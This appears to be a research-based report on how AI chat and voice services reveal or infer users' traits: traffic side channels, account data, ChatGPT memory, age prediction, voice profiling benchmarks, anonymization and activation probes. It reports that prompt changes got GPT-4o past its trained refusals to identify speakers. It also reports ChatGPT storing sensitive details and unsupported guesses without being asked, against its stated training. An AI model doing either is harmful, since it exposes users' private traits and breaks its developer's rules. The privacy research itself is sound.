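McDonald and Bar Or also considered a case where only one conversation in 10,000 is about the target topic. For 17 models, they projected that an eavesdropper could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. Microsoft (2025) concluded that a government could "reliably identify" people who ask about a sensitive subject, but cautioned that the precision figures were projections from limited data.

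The projection overstates how well the attack would work, for the same reason as the claim about Reddit matches at very low base rates. Even if the programs had raised no false alarms on the 11,716 unrelated questions, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as one in 3,900. At that rate, 10,000 ordinary conversations would produce two or three false alarms, while the program would find the one real target at most one time in five. The experiment also used a single narrow topic and only opening questions. However, the attack improved with more training data, and an eavesdropper who follows one person for months would have many chances to detect the topic.

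#### What the fixes achieved

OpenAI and xAI introduced protections in August 2025, Mistral in September, and Microsoft in October for models on its Azure cloud service. OpenAI and Microsoft add meaningless text of random length to each piece of a reply, and Mistral does something similar. Some other providers declined to act or never answered. All of the Whisper Leak results predate these fixes.

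McDonald and Bar Or tested three defenses on GPT-4o mini, a model that was unusually hard to protect:

| Defense | What the service does | Attack score without it | Attack score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Adds text of random length to each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batching | Sends five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Fake packets | Sends dummy pieces at random moments | 98.1% | 93.3% |

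Batching protected most of the other models much better, but it makes the text appear in bursts. Fake packets avoid this but double or triple the traffic.

These reductions look small, but Microsoft considers the remaining risk on Azure no longer practical. The projections for rare topics help explain why. In the main test, the same model on Azure scored 93.4% without padding, close to its later score with padding. At that level, an eavesdropper trying to catch a tenth of the target conversations could expect only about 2% of alarms to be correct. A modest drop in the score can therefore make the attack far less useful against rare topics, though the effect is smaller for common ones.

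The fixes also don't reach every product built on these models. In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found full defenses in only one of seven common ways of deploying a chat application. They could infer the topics of medical and legal chats with about 90% accuracy.

A test from September 2026 suggests that unprotected traffic still reveals a good deal. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks on Cloud*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten open-weight models that they ran themselves. They could infer from the encrypted traffic which of six kinds of request a user had made, such as summarizing or writing code, with 76.7% accuracy, compared with about 17% for random guessing. But they used only ten different prompts of each kind, so accuracy on new requests could be lower. Their result also can't show how well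 the protections at OpenAI or Microsoft still work.

Agents may leave clearer traffic patterns than chatbots because they also search, open files and use other tools. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) found that an eavesdropper can tell from encrypted traffic which agents a person uses, and can then infer traits such as the person's occupation. For instance, a user who frequently runs an agent for legal research is probably a lawyer.

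## What do account data, device data and stored memory add?

A chat service can usually identify a user from the name on the account, without analysing typing rhythm. Products differ in how much account data they pass to the model. The best-documented case is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found that it puts the user's email address in the model's context whenever the user is logged in to an Anthropic account. A work address often contains the user's full name and employer, which is more than a model could infer from most messages.

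Claude Code can expose a user's name in other ways. It works in a folder on the user's computer, and the folder's path often includes a username. Git, which tracks changes to code, stores the author's name and email in its settings. Claude Code also keeps memory files with facts about the user. In a sample that Zhong and colleagues published, one line of such a file contained the user's name, pronouns and employer.

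ChatGPT relies more on what users have said or uploaded before. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions (standing guidance that the user writes), uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. The next table lists information that the company behind each of these two products receives, and shows which of it is known to reach the model.

| Information | Does it reach the model? |
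|---|---|
| Date and time | Claude Code supplies the date, and ChatGPT's published sample replies mention the day and the hour |
| Account email | Yes in Claude Code, but OpenAI doesn't list it as a source for ChatGPT's memory |
| Account name | ChatGPT may use it if the user lets it refer to past chats |
| Custom instructions | Yes |
| Past chats and saved memories | Yes, when ChatGPT treats them as relevant |
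| Files and connected apps | Yes, if the user has uploaded or connected them, and coding tools can read files on the computer |
| Approximate location | Yes, if the user has mentioned it before, and the company can also pass on its own estimate from the internet address |
| Device, browser and language settings | Not among the sources OpenAI lists for memory, though a company can pass them on |
| Age of the account and usual hours of use | Not among those sources either, but OpenAI uses both to predict age |

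### Why home tests of recognition mislead

If a programmer pastes an unpublished essay into Claude Code, asks who wrote it, and gets the right name, the model may have recognized the prose, or it could have taken the name from the email address, the folder path or a memory file. Desai and colleagues switched to APIs for this reason.

Account data can also let a model recall other facts about the user. Zhong and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6 who its user was and asked what it knew about that person. Given a name and professional background, it recalled specific public achievements for 61% to 71% of the famous people tested. With only an email address, it was less certain but still recognized some of them. In a home test, a model can therefore describe the writer's career and interests in detail without inferring any of it from the essay.

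ChatGPT's temporary chats don't create memories, but they can still use existing memories and custom instructions unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before the conversation starts. ChatGPT sometimes lists the sources of a personalized reply, but according to OpenAI the list may omit some of what shaped the reply. The model's reasoning is not a reliable check either. Zhong and colleagues found that it mentioned a recognizable user in fewer than 1% of trials, even though some users' identities changed the model's answers.

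Using a friend's account keeps the writer's own account details out of the context, but the friend may have mentioned the writer in earlier chats. A simple control is to paste in text by someone else and ask the same question. If the model still names the account holder, the name is coming from the context. The cleanest test is to send only the text through an API, with no tools, files or memory attached.

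### How ChatGPT turned requests into stored traits

A model can infer much more from a year of conversations than from one. Memory reduces this difference by giving the model a summary of earlier conversations at the start of a new one. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied what ChatGPT stored in memory about 80 regular users, mostly in the United States and western Europe, who exported their data under EU law and donated it.

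Dash and colleagues studied a system in which ChatGPT saved each memory as a short sentence during a conversation, using an internal tool called "bio". They searched 80 people's exports for this tool and found 2,050 memory entries from 65 of them. The conversations that produced these entries contained 22,971 user messages, or about one entry for every 11 messages.

When one participant wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." This is a reasonable guess, but the participant might have been making a playlist for someone else. The entry records neither the original request nor any doubt, so a model that reads it months later has no sign that it was a guess rather than something the user said.

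#### Who decided what to save?

Only 84 of the 2,050 entries (4%) followed a message with a phrase such as "remember", "note that" or "add to memory". ChatGPT created the other 96% without a detected request. The search could have missed requests worded differently, such as "keep in mind that I don't eat meat". It could also have missed requests in other languages, since the phrases given in the paper are all English and 48 of the participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain.

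A second study suggests that missed requests don't explain much of the result. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) looked at the ChatGPT memories of the 1,057 people whose chats Zaman and Garimella had analyzed. They searched for requests in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for misspellings, and still found that ChatGPT had created over 95% of the entries without being asked.

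OpenAI had told users that ChatGPT might save useful details without a request, so the 96% doesn't show that the company broke its own rules. But OpenAI also said it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information on its own initiative. Dash and colleagues found that 7% of the entries contained data in the special categories of EU law, such as health, religion or political opinions. About 35% of participants had health information in their stored memories.

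#### How much of it was personal?

Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o label the entries, and it found personal data in 28% of them, most often names and details of people's economic, social or cultural identity. The 28% figure is approximate, since GPT-4o's labels agreed with those of human annotators only 74% of the time on average. It also seems low as a legal estimate, because EU law counts any information relating to an identifiable person as personal data, which arguably covers nearly everything in the memory of a named account.

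GPT-4o also found psychological information in 52% of the entries, and its agreement with the human annotators on this category was 93%. The category is broad enough to include an entry noting that a user had not known what a Gantt chart was. Nearly three quarters of the psychological entries recorded desires, which include ordinary preferences and goals. Only 14% recorded emotions, though some of those were intimate, such as an entry about a user who felt lonely despite having friends and family.

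#### How accurate were the memories?

The paper reports that 84% of memories were directly grounded in what users had said. The methods section defines grounding as the share of a memory's words that appear somewhere in the user's text. Common words will usually appear in a long history, so a high score doesn't prove that a memory is true.

In a second, more informative test, Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether each memory followed from the user's messages. It classified 77% as stating or paraphrasing something the user had written, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. The Nirvana entry was among those rated weakly supported. Some of the entries rated unsupported were probably correct, because ChatGPT had taken them from uploaded files that GPT-4o did not have access to. For example, one participant asked for a cover letter and uploaded a file,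 and ChatGPT saved the participant's name.

A memory can also be accurate when ChatGPT saves it but misleading later. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT tended to record passing complaints about symptoms as lasting facts about a person's health. If someone asks about a week of poor sleep, ChatGPT may treat them in later chats as a person with a sleep problem.

### How memory works now

OpenAI has since replaced this system for most purposes. According to OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, the original saved memories from 2024 were like a few notes taken during a conversation. In April 2025 the company added a background process called dreaming, which reviews many past chats and selects what to keep. The 2026 version uses this process to maintain a broad, regularly updated summary instead of a list of separate items. Users can switch back to the old list where that option is available.

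Both studies of ChatGPT's memory counted only entries made with the older tool, so they can't show what dreaming stores. We would learn little from repeating the 96% count, because the new process is designed to work without requests. We don't yet have a comparable independent count of how often the new summaries contain sensitive details or unsupported guesses.

OpenAI's examples show how detailed stored memory can be. When a user asks for help with a trip to Singapore, the model steers them away from crowded food courts because they "dislike cramped solo seating". In another, the user asks for takeout that is still open, and the model starts from the part of California where they live. The old memory system might have kept suggesting restaurants in Singapore after the trip. The new one is supposed to change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

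On the company's own tests, factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% with the new system in 2026, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. These tests measure whether the model uses relevant facts, but not whether users expected it to keep them.

Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but the summary doesn't include everything. Selecting "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT bring up a subject less often but doesn't delete the chat or file it came from. Deleting a chat may leave a separate memory made from it in place. To remove a fact completely, a user has to find every place it appears, including old chats, uploaded files and connected apps. ChatGPT can also use remembered details to write web searches, so a user's diet or location may end up in a search for restaurants.

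### Age prediction

Age prediction is the clearest example of a chat service using incidental signals to make a decision about its users. OpenAI began introducing it in January 2026. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the account's age, the times of day when the person is usually active, patterns of use over time and the person's stated age. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics that people talk about.

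Llama 3.3 got the age bracket right for only about half of Zaman and Garimella's donors from text alone, so it makes sense to combine text with other signals. But those signals have weaknesses too. For example, a new account may belong to an adult who has just started using ChatGPT.

A separate model uses this information to judge whether the user is under 18, so the chat model doesn't need the information itself. That judgment determines how ChatGPT treats the user. It can override the date of birth the user gave, and it can change over time. When OpenAI is unsure, it chooses the more restricted version.

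#### What happens to a user judged to be a minor

Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically moved such users to ChatGPT for Teens. They keep their accounts and get an email and a prompt to verify their age. ChatGPT then shows no ads and limits graphic violence, sexual or romantic roleplay, dangerous viral challenges and content that promotes extreme dieting. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), it also reminds users to take breaks and steers those who seem to want a finished assignment towards step-by-step help.

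These protections can fail even when the prediction is correct. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports that some safeguards worked in tests by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media but others failed, including alerts to parents about self-harm.

Anthropic doesn't allow anyone under 18 to use Claude, so its users have more to lose from a wrong guess about their age. In December 2025 the company announced that it would flag suspected minors and deactivate their accounts, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic's new ID checks for Claude won't save Fable 5*. It also uses age data from outside the chat. New laws in some US states require app stores to verify users' ages and share the result with app developers. Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains that the Claude app blocks people whom the store has identified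 as under 18.

#### How often is it wrong?

OpenAI gives no error rates in its announcement of age prediction or on its help page. The best available figure comes from The Wall Street Journal, which reported that the system had misclassified about 12% of minors as adults (cited in Keegan, *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*). Keegan doesn't say how OpenAI measured this. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* says the figure applied "at one point", so the current rate may differ. OpenAI replied that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof.

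Engadget calculates that with about 100 million teenagers using ChatGPT each week, a 12% error rate would affect millions of minors. That estimate may be too high, because teenagers who state their real age go straight to the teen version, so the errors matter mainly for those who lie. But these teenagers may be the hardest to detect, since some of them are trying to pass as adults. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows how well the company identifies teenagers who lied about their age or are logged out.

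The 12% figure also doesn't measure the opposite error, treating an adult as a child. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes complaints from such adults but gives no error rate. Without one, we can't calculate what share of people in teen mode are minors, but if few users are minors, many of the people in teen mode could be adults. OpenAI uses the restricted version when it is unsure of a user's age, which protects more minors but also restricts more adults.

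#### How an adult can appeal

Adults moved to ChatGPT's teen version can appeal through Persona, an outside company that checks ages. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a photo of a government ID, or both. OpenAI says Persona deletes these images within seven days and sends OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. After a successful check, the account returns to normal and OpenAI stops predicting the user's age.

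If OpenAI misjudges a user's age because of their hours of use or topics of conversation, the user can appeal to correct the error, but must give up some privacy by disclosing their face or an official document. Someone who doesn't want OpenAI to guess their age can verify it in advance, but not every account offers this option.

Claude's checks may collect more, including a scan of a passport or driver's license, a selfie or video, and a scan of the user's facial geometry, according to the Miami Herald. Anthropic says the checks apply to a small group of users whose accounts it has flagged but not banned, and give them a way to appeal.

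### Are chats more revealing than searches and videos?

Companies inferred people's traits from searches and viewing habits long before chatbots existed. To compare these sources with chatbot conversations, Zaman and Garimella studied 212 of their Indian donors who had also provided their Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube viewing histories. They used Llama 3.3 to infer six traits from each source separately. The table shows the weighted F1 scores.

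| Trait | Google searches | YouTube searches | YouTube viewing | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Education | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Vote | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Religion | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Income | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Gender | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

ChatGPT conversations were the best source for age, education and voting preference, while searches were better for religion and income. Zaman and Garimella think this is because people explain their circumstances in chats but search for specific things. For example, a search for a particular hymn can reveal someone's religion, and a conversation about a job application may reveal their age and schooling. Viewing history was the weakest source for every trait except religion, perhaps because many videos appeal to all sorts of people.

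The gender scores look better than they are because 174 of the 212 donors were men, so always answering "man" would have scored about 0.74. The differences between the sources on gender are also too small to mean much in a group of this size. The gap on religion is larger, but most Indians are Hindu, so the base rate may explain much of each of the four scores.

The model seemed to need a smaller share of people's YouTube searches than of their ChatGPT histories to infer traits. On average, it settled on the correct gender after 7% of a person's searches, compared with 12% of their ChatGPT history. Because the two histories can differ greatly in length, these percentages don't show which source reveals more per search or message.

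The comparison may also underestimate what chats reveal to OpenAI, which has the complete histories. Before testing the ChatGPT histories, Zaman and Garimella removed the messages in which people described themselves, and they don't describe doing the same for the searches. Llama 3.3 found personal information in 34.5% of the 1.24 million unfiltered messages, most often about work, education or daily habits.

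They also didn't test what a model could infer from all four sources together. Google could come closest to combining them, since it runs the search engine, YouTube and the Gemini chatbot. Because the sources have different strengths, a combined profile would probably be more accurate than one from any single source, at least for traits such as religion and age where one source is clearly better than the others.

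## What does a voice reveal beyond the words?

If the writer of the boiler message had spoken it instead, the missing apostrophe would have been inaudible and "tmrw" would have come out as "tomorrow". But the recording might have contained other clues, such as a teenager's voice, a Yorkshire accent, a yawn, or a parent talking in the next room. More than 150 million people have used ChatGPT through features such as voice and dictation, according to 吕 (2026), *OpenAI更新语音模型，C端交互体验向谷歌、豆包看齐*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. How many of the recording's clues reach the model depends on how the voice service works.

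### Two ways to build a voice assistant

The older design runs three programs in sequence. The first turns speech into text, the second, a language model, writes an answer, and the third reads it aloud. ChatGPT's original voice mode worked this way, and 吕 notes that it lost tone, emotion and background noise in the first step.

An audio language model takes in the sound directly. An encoder converts each short stretch of the recording into a list of numbers, which the model processes together with any text. OpenAI adopted this design with GPT-4o in 2024. Its successor, GPT-Live, now powers ChatGPT Voice, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). Developers can still build either kind of service, since the models in OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) include one that holds spoken conversations and another that transcribes speech.

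| Signal | Does the model get it in a pipeline? | Does an audio language model get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Words and phrasing | Yes | Yes |
| Pitch and tone of voice | No | Yes |
| Accent | Only through word choice and transcription errors | Yes |
| Pauses and hesitations | Only if the transcript marks them | Yes |
| Breathing, coughs and yawns | Usually not | Yes |
| Background noise | No, though the transcript may include other people's words | Yes |

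The table applies only to the model. With either design, the company usually receives the recording and can analyze it with other software.

Transcription errors can hint at an accent because speech recognition works better for some accents than for others. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated test clips in many accents and discarded any in which a standard recognizer got more than 5% of the words wrong. This removed 9.2% of the African English clips and 6.8% of the Indian English ones, compared with 1.4% to 5.3% for varieties of Chinese. Some of the errors may have come from the artificial voices rather than the recognizer.

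### What a transcript gives away

Tsaprazlis and colleagues built SPARC to measure how much the words alone reveal about a speaker. It contains transcripts from two collections of English-language podcasts, with more than 12,500 speakers. In some trials, a model received about 200 words from an unknown speaker and 20 utterances from a known one, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be the same person. In other trials, it rated how likely two different speakers were to have the same sex, age group or accent.

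The next table gives equal error rates for the first collection, meaning the error rate at the threshold where false and missed matches are equally common. A perfect attacker would score 0%, and random guessing would score 50%.

| What the model had to judge | GPT-5-mini | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, texts from different episodes | 28.5% | 28.1% |
| Same person, texts from one episode | 34.5% | 32.2% |
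| Same accent group | 26.8% | 32.0% |
| Same sex | 37.7% | 42.0% |
| Same age group | 45.9% | 48.1% |

The trials within one episode test whether the models simply match topics, since both the right and the wrong speaker were on the same show. SentenceBERT, an older program that compares texts by meaning, had an error rate of 35% across episodes but 46% within one, so it relied heavily on the topic. The language models' error rates rose much less. They may still have used personal facts that speakers mentioned, so the result doesn't isolate speaking style.

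A transcript can reveal an accent because people with different accents also use different words, such as "mum". The task was coarse, since SPARC has only two accent groups, North American and everything else. The labels are also uncertain, because programs inferred them from the recordings. When human listeners checked 50 recordings for each trait, they agreed with 98% of the labels for sex, 88% for accent and only 64% for age. Bad labels may therefore partly explain the poor results on age.

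Like typing rhythm, transcripts are better for checking a suspicion than for finding an unknown person. At a threshold where GPT-5-mini wrongly matched 1% of transcript pairs from different speakers, it recognized 27.7% of pairs from the same speaker. Someone who compared an anonymous transcript with 1,000 known speakers would get about ten false matches, with only about a one in four chance that the right person was also matched. Stronger models would probably do better.

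### What audio language models infer from the sound

*HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of trait inference from sound. The researchers played 22,064 clips to 13 audio language models and asked about eight traits of the speakers. They told each model to act as a forensic voice profiler and ignore the words. Many of the clips came from public lectures whose speakers had published biographies.

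The table shows the share of correct answers for seven of the traits. The last column gives the accuracy Tsaprazlis and colleagues reported for specialist classifiers, which are programs trained to recognize only one trait.

| Trait | Average of nine open models | Best of all 13 | Specialist classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 93% | 96% | 98% |
| Age group | 31% | 50% | 70% |
| Accent | 26% | 54% | 83% |
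| Health | 43% | 50% | – |
| Weight | 25% | 44% | – |
| Education | 15% | 58% | – |
| Income | 26% | 61% | – |

Specialist classifiers are quite simple. Those in *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (2026), for example, reduce each utterance to 192 numbers that describe the voice. A small network predicts the trait from these numbers, and the researchers average its predictions over everything the person said. The specialists in the table were tested on different recordings and categories from the audio models, so the comparison is rough. The age specialist chose among only three groups, which made its task easier, but the accent specialist chose among 16 English dialects.

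Audio models are clearly good at inferring gender, where random guessing would score 50%. The published examples include four age groups and seven accent groups, so random guessing would score at most about 25% on age and 14% on accent. The average open model did only slightly better than chance on age. The age scoring may also have been lenient, since one model estimated that a "senior adult" and an "elderly" speaker were both 50 to 60, and the paper presents both answers as successes.

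The accent result is more convincing because some of the speakers seem to have been reading the same passage aloud, in which case only the sound could have revealed their accents. The models' explanations include the words "Stella" from one speaker, "slabs" from another and "snack" from a third, all of which occur in a standard passage that researchers use to compare accents. Asking the model Qwen3-Omni-Flash to describe the voice step by step before answering raised its accuracy on accent from about 6% to 28%, but similar prompts made some other models worse.

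#### Health, education and income

The result on health is weak. The examples use two labels, healthy and ill. If these were the only labels, the best model did no better than random guessing. Many of these clips also contained coughs, laughter or throat clearing instead of speech, so we can learn little from them about whether a voice assistant could detect an illness from a conversation.

MERaLiON was the second-best model on income, with 52%. But *HearSay* also tested the models on empty recordings to find their default answers, and MERaLiON's answers were almost the same with and without a voice. Its high score therefore probably reflects lucky default answers rather than an ability to infer income from a voice. Picking the best of 13 models for each trait risks mistaking this kind of luck for ability.

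On education, Qwen3-Omni-Flash scored 58%. No other model scored above 21%, while random guessing among the four levels in the examples would score 25%. In explaining one correct guess of a doctorate, a model cited the formal academic setting in which the person was speaking. A model that hears a lecture can guess that the lecturer has a degree without learning anything from the voice itself.

The team tried to rule out clues in the words by giving models only the transcripts, and the best scores then fell below random guessing. This control is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that guessed every time should have scored about as well as chance. Many of the answers may have been refusals, which the study counted as wrong.

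Models score much higher in tests where the words can also provide clues. *The Man Behind the Sound* (2025) used clips from television dramas and combined an audio model with a text model that reasoned about the audio model's output. With Qwen2-Audio and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the system scored 96% on health and 79% on income, whereas Qwen2-Audio alone scored 49% and 16% in HearSay. Television characters tend to talk about their illnesses and jobs, and scripts make these details clear to the audience.

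#### Emotion

Audio models also struggle to recognize emotion when the words give no hint of it. *VoxSafeBench* describes an earlier benchmark, LISTEN, in which models tended to answer "neutral" and scored close to chance. In one of *VoxSafeBench*'s own tests, an angry speaker asked an otherwise harmless question, such as how to use a freshly sharpened knife. The best of eight models, Gemini 3 Flash, acknowledged the anger in 20% of its answers, and six of the others did so in about 1% or fewer. Human listeners identified the emotion in 91% of the clips they checked.

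However, a model can detect a cue without mentioning it. When the team asked directly, the strongest models could usually identify cues such as a child's voice. A low score for acknowledging anger therefore does not measure how well a model hears it. The team had also reminded the models that the speaker's voice and surroundings might matter, so the models would probably acknowledge such cues even less often in ordinary use.

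#### Languages and groups

Most of this evidence comes from English. HearSay includes many accents but little speech in other languages, and about 78% of SPARC's speakers have North American accents. Human listeners could identify each accent in VoxSafeBench more than 90% of the time, but there were only two listeners, and the team had chosen voices with clear traits. HearSay's averages combine all groups of speakers, so they can hide uneven errors like those Llama 3.3 made with women and older people in the ChatGPT histories.

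### What models may say about a speaker

In HearSay, an audio version of GPT-4o scored zero on speakers' weight because it refused every question on the topic. Since OpenAI trained GPT-4o to decline some questions about voices, its scores reflect that training as well as its ability.

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes the rules. GPT-4o should refuse to identify people by their voices, though it may name Abraham Lincoln if someone recites the opening of the Gettysburg Address. Training raised the share of correct refusals from 83% to 98%. OpenAI divides questions about traits into two categories:

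- "Ungrounded inference" covers traits that sound alone can't establish, such as intelligence, religion, occupation or gender identity. The model should refuse.
- "Sensitive trait attribution" covers traits that sound could plausibly reveal, such as accent or nationality. The model should give a cautious answer, for example that the speaker sounds British.

GPT-4o handled 84% of trait questions correctly, up from 60%. It still got about one in six wrong, either by answering a question it should have refused or by handling a permitted one badly.

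HearSay provides an outside check, though on models that are now old. The table shows how often three of them refused.

| Question about | GPT-4o audio | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 63% | 2% | 1% |
| Age | 26% | 8% | 0% |
| Accent | 54% | 16% | 1% |
| Health | 20% | 13% | 1% |
| Education | 65% | 21% | 29% |
| Income | 94% | 61% | 46% |
| Weight | 100% | 44% | 1% |

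GPT-4o's refusals on income and weight fit OpenAI's rules, which class inferences about socio-economic status and appearance as ungrounded. But the model refused more than half of the questions about accent, which it was supposed to answer cautiously, and only a fifth of those about health. The study counted "I cannot determine" as a refusal, so some refusals may have been honest statements of uncertainty.

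A short instruction to avoid speculating about sensitive traits raised refusal rates in six other models from 28% to nearly 100% for income and from 5% to 58% for education, but refusals for gender stayed below 1%. The models may not have treated inferring gender as speculation, since they could nearly always identify it from the voice.

*The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models* (2025) found that simple changes to the prompt could get GPT-4o to infer a speaker's identity, gender and emotional state, even though it was trained to refuse. OpenAI's 98% measures how often the model refuses ordinary requests, so it doesn't show how well the model resists someone determined to get an answer.

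Less information is available about the voice models that replaced GPT-4o. For OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), testers tried to make the model identify speakers and infer sensitive traits. OpenAI reports that later rounds of testing confirmed its safeguards. The card gives figures for other risks, such as emotional reliance and sexual content, but not for these two behaviors, so outsiders can't tell from it whether GPT-Live handles them better or worse than GPT-4o did in 2024. OpenAI has since updated the model to GPT-Live-1.1 and lists that version's card on its *Deployment safety* page.

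These limits apply only to what the chat model tells people. A company that has the recordings could still run a specialist classifier on them, which would also be more accurate on age and accent.

### How to disguise a voice

Voice anonymization changes a recording so that listeners and programs can't recognize the speaker but can still understand the speech. Systems differ in detail, but most follow three steps:

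1. Separate what the person said from how their voice sounds. The content can be a transcript or a series of numbers that represent the speech sounds. Some systems also extract pitch and rhythm, which carry much of the emotion.
2. Discard the numbers that describe the speaker's voice and substitute those of another voice, real or artificial.
3. Generate new audio from the content and the substitute voice.

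*LiveAnon* (2026) converts a person's voice while they are still speaking, using a three-second sample of one volunteer's voice as the target for every speaker. If it worked perfectly, everyone would sound like that volunteer.

The separation in the first step is difficult because one feature can carry several kinds of information. A rising pitch may signal a question, excitement or a personal habit. Keeping the rising pitch preserves emotion but may help someone recognize the speaker.

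#### Measuring the disguise

Researchers compare systems in the VoicePrivacy Challenge. *Listen to the Features* (2026) describes the test as a game between a user and an attacker. The attacker's program converts two recordings into lists of numbers and classifies them as the same speaker if the similarity between the lists exceeds a threshold. The privacy score is this program's equal error rate, so here a higher number is better for the speaker.

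*The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026) reports that the error rate for recognizing speakers from original recordings was 4.6% in the 2024 challenge. The rate for the transcripts in SPARC was about 28%, which roughly indicates how much more identifying a voice is than the words. Of the 28 anonymization systems submitted to the challenge that raised the rate to at least 10%, 21 raised it to at least 20%, and the best came close to 50%, the level of random guessing.

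That system transcribed the speech and had a synthetic voice read out the text. This disguises the speaker very effectively because the system has to pass on hardly any of the original sound. But it also loses the speaker's tone unless it transfers the emotion separately. If it transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", the new voice will say "fifty" clearly, and the listener will have no reason to suspect an error.

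The challenge measures both kinds of loss. For intelligibility, a speech recognizer transcribes the disguised recordings, and the researchers calculate the word error rate, which is the number of mistakes divided by the number of words spoken. For emotion, a program classifies the recordings, and the researchers average its accuracy across emotions so that a common one doesn't dominate. The organizers rank systems on each measure at four privacy levels, which require equal error rates of at least 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, so a system that preserves emotion well but hides the speaker poorly can't win at the stricter levels.

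#### Stronger attackers

A privacy score depends on how good the attacker is. The challenge assumes that attackers can run their own recordings through the same anonymization system and train on the results. An attacker trained only on ordinary speech would make more mistakes, which would make the anonymization look more effective than it is.

Even the challenge's standard attacker was too weak. In *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025), other teams attacked a set of the 2024 systems, and the best attackers reduced the equal error rate by 25% to 44% relative to the baseline attacker. Reductions of that size would lower a 40% rate to between 22% and 30%. The 2026 challenge uses a stronger attacker, already trained on a large amount of converted speech. *LiveAnon* points out that scores from the 2024 and 2026 challenges are therefore not directly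 comparable, so a lower score in 2026 doesn't mean that the disguise is worse.

The 2024 scores also average separate tests on men and women, so the attacker can't tell two speakers apart by gender alone. A disguise could therefore score close to 50% even if it left every speaker's gender obvious.

*VoxGuard* (2025) tested whether disguised voices still reveal gender and accent. An attacker who only measured how similar two disguised voices were did little better than chance at judging whether the speakers shared either trait. An attacker might do better by disguising recordings of people whose gender is known and training a classifier on the results.

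#### The words remain

An anonymization system that preserves every word a speaker says also preserves whatever those words reveal about the speaker. The challenge's privacy test largely misses this problem because it uses LibriSpeech, a collection of recordings in which people read books aloud and so mostly speak someone else's words. Tsaprazlis and colleagues report that earlier researchers could still partly match speakers in these recordings from the text alone. One reason was that recordings by the same person shared keywords, presumably because they came from the same book.

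In an interview or a chat with a voice assistant, the words are the speaker's own. An attacker who can't recognize the disguised voice can transcribe the recording and compare the text with other things the person has said, as in SPARC. Releasing less speech gives some protection. When Tsaprazlis and colleagues cut the anonymous text from 200 words to 50, GPT-5-mini's equal error rate rose from 28.5% to 35%. Giving the attacker five utterances by the known speaker instead of 20 raised it less, to 32.6%. But even a short excerpt can identify a speaker who mentions an employer and a home town, because an agent with web search can use those facts even if the voice is disguised.

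## How do models use what they infer about a user?

A language model can infer that its user is a woman, a teenager or a nurse and still give the answer it would give anyone else. To test whether an inference affects the answer, researchers find the language model's internal representation of the user, called the user model, then alter it and check whether the answer changes.

### Reading the user model with a linear probe

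As a model processes a conversation, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's activations. If the model represents wealthy users differently from poor ones, the activations should differ in some regular way, and a linear probe is a simple formula for finding the difference:

*z* = *w* · *h* + *b*

Here *h* is the list of activations and *w* is a list of weights. The formula multiplies each activation by its weight, sums the results and adds a constant, *b*, to get the score *z*. A positive score points to one group, such as wealthy users, and a negative score to the other. The probability of the first group is 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)). To train the probe, researchers run the model on conversations with users whose traits they know, then adjust *w* and *b*, but not the language model itself, until the scores separate the groups as well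 as possible.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of User Are You?*, trained probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status on several open-weight chatbots. They had few labeled conversations with real people, so they used ChatGPT and Llama to play the users. In a talk about this line of work, co-author Viegas (2024) said the probes told upper from lower socioeconomic status with 97% accuracy, with similar results for the other traits. Without retraining, the gender probe was also right for 89.5% of real Reddit users who had stated their gender.

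A probe can find information that the model never uses, so accuracy alone doesn't show that the user model matters. To test that, Chen and colleagues changed the activations while the model was working:

*h*′ = *h* + *αw*

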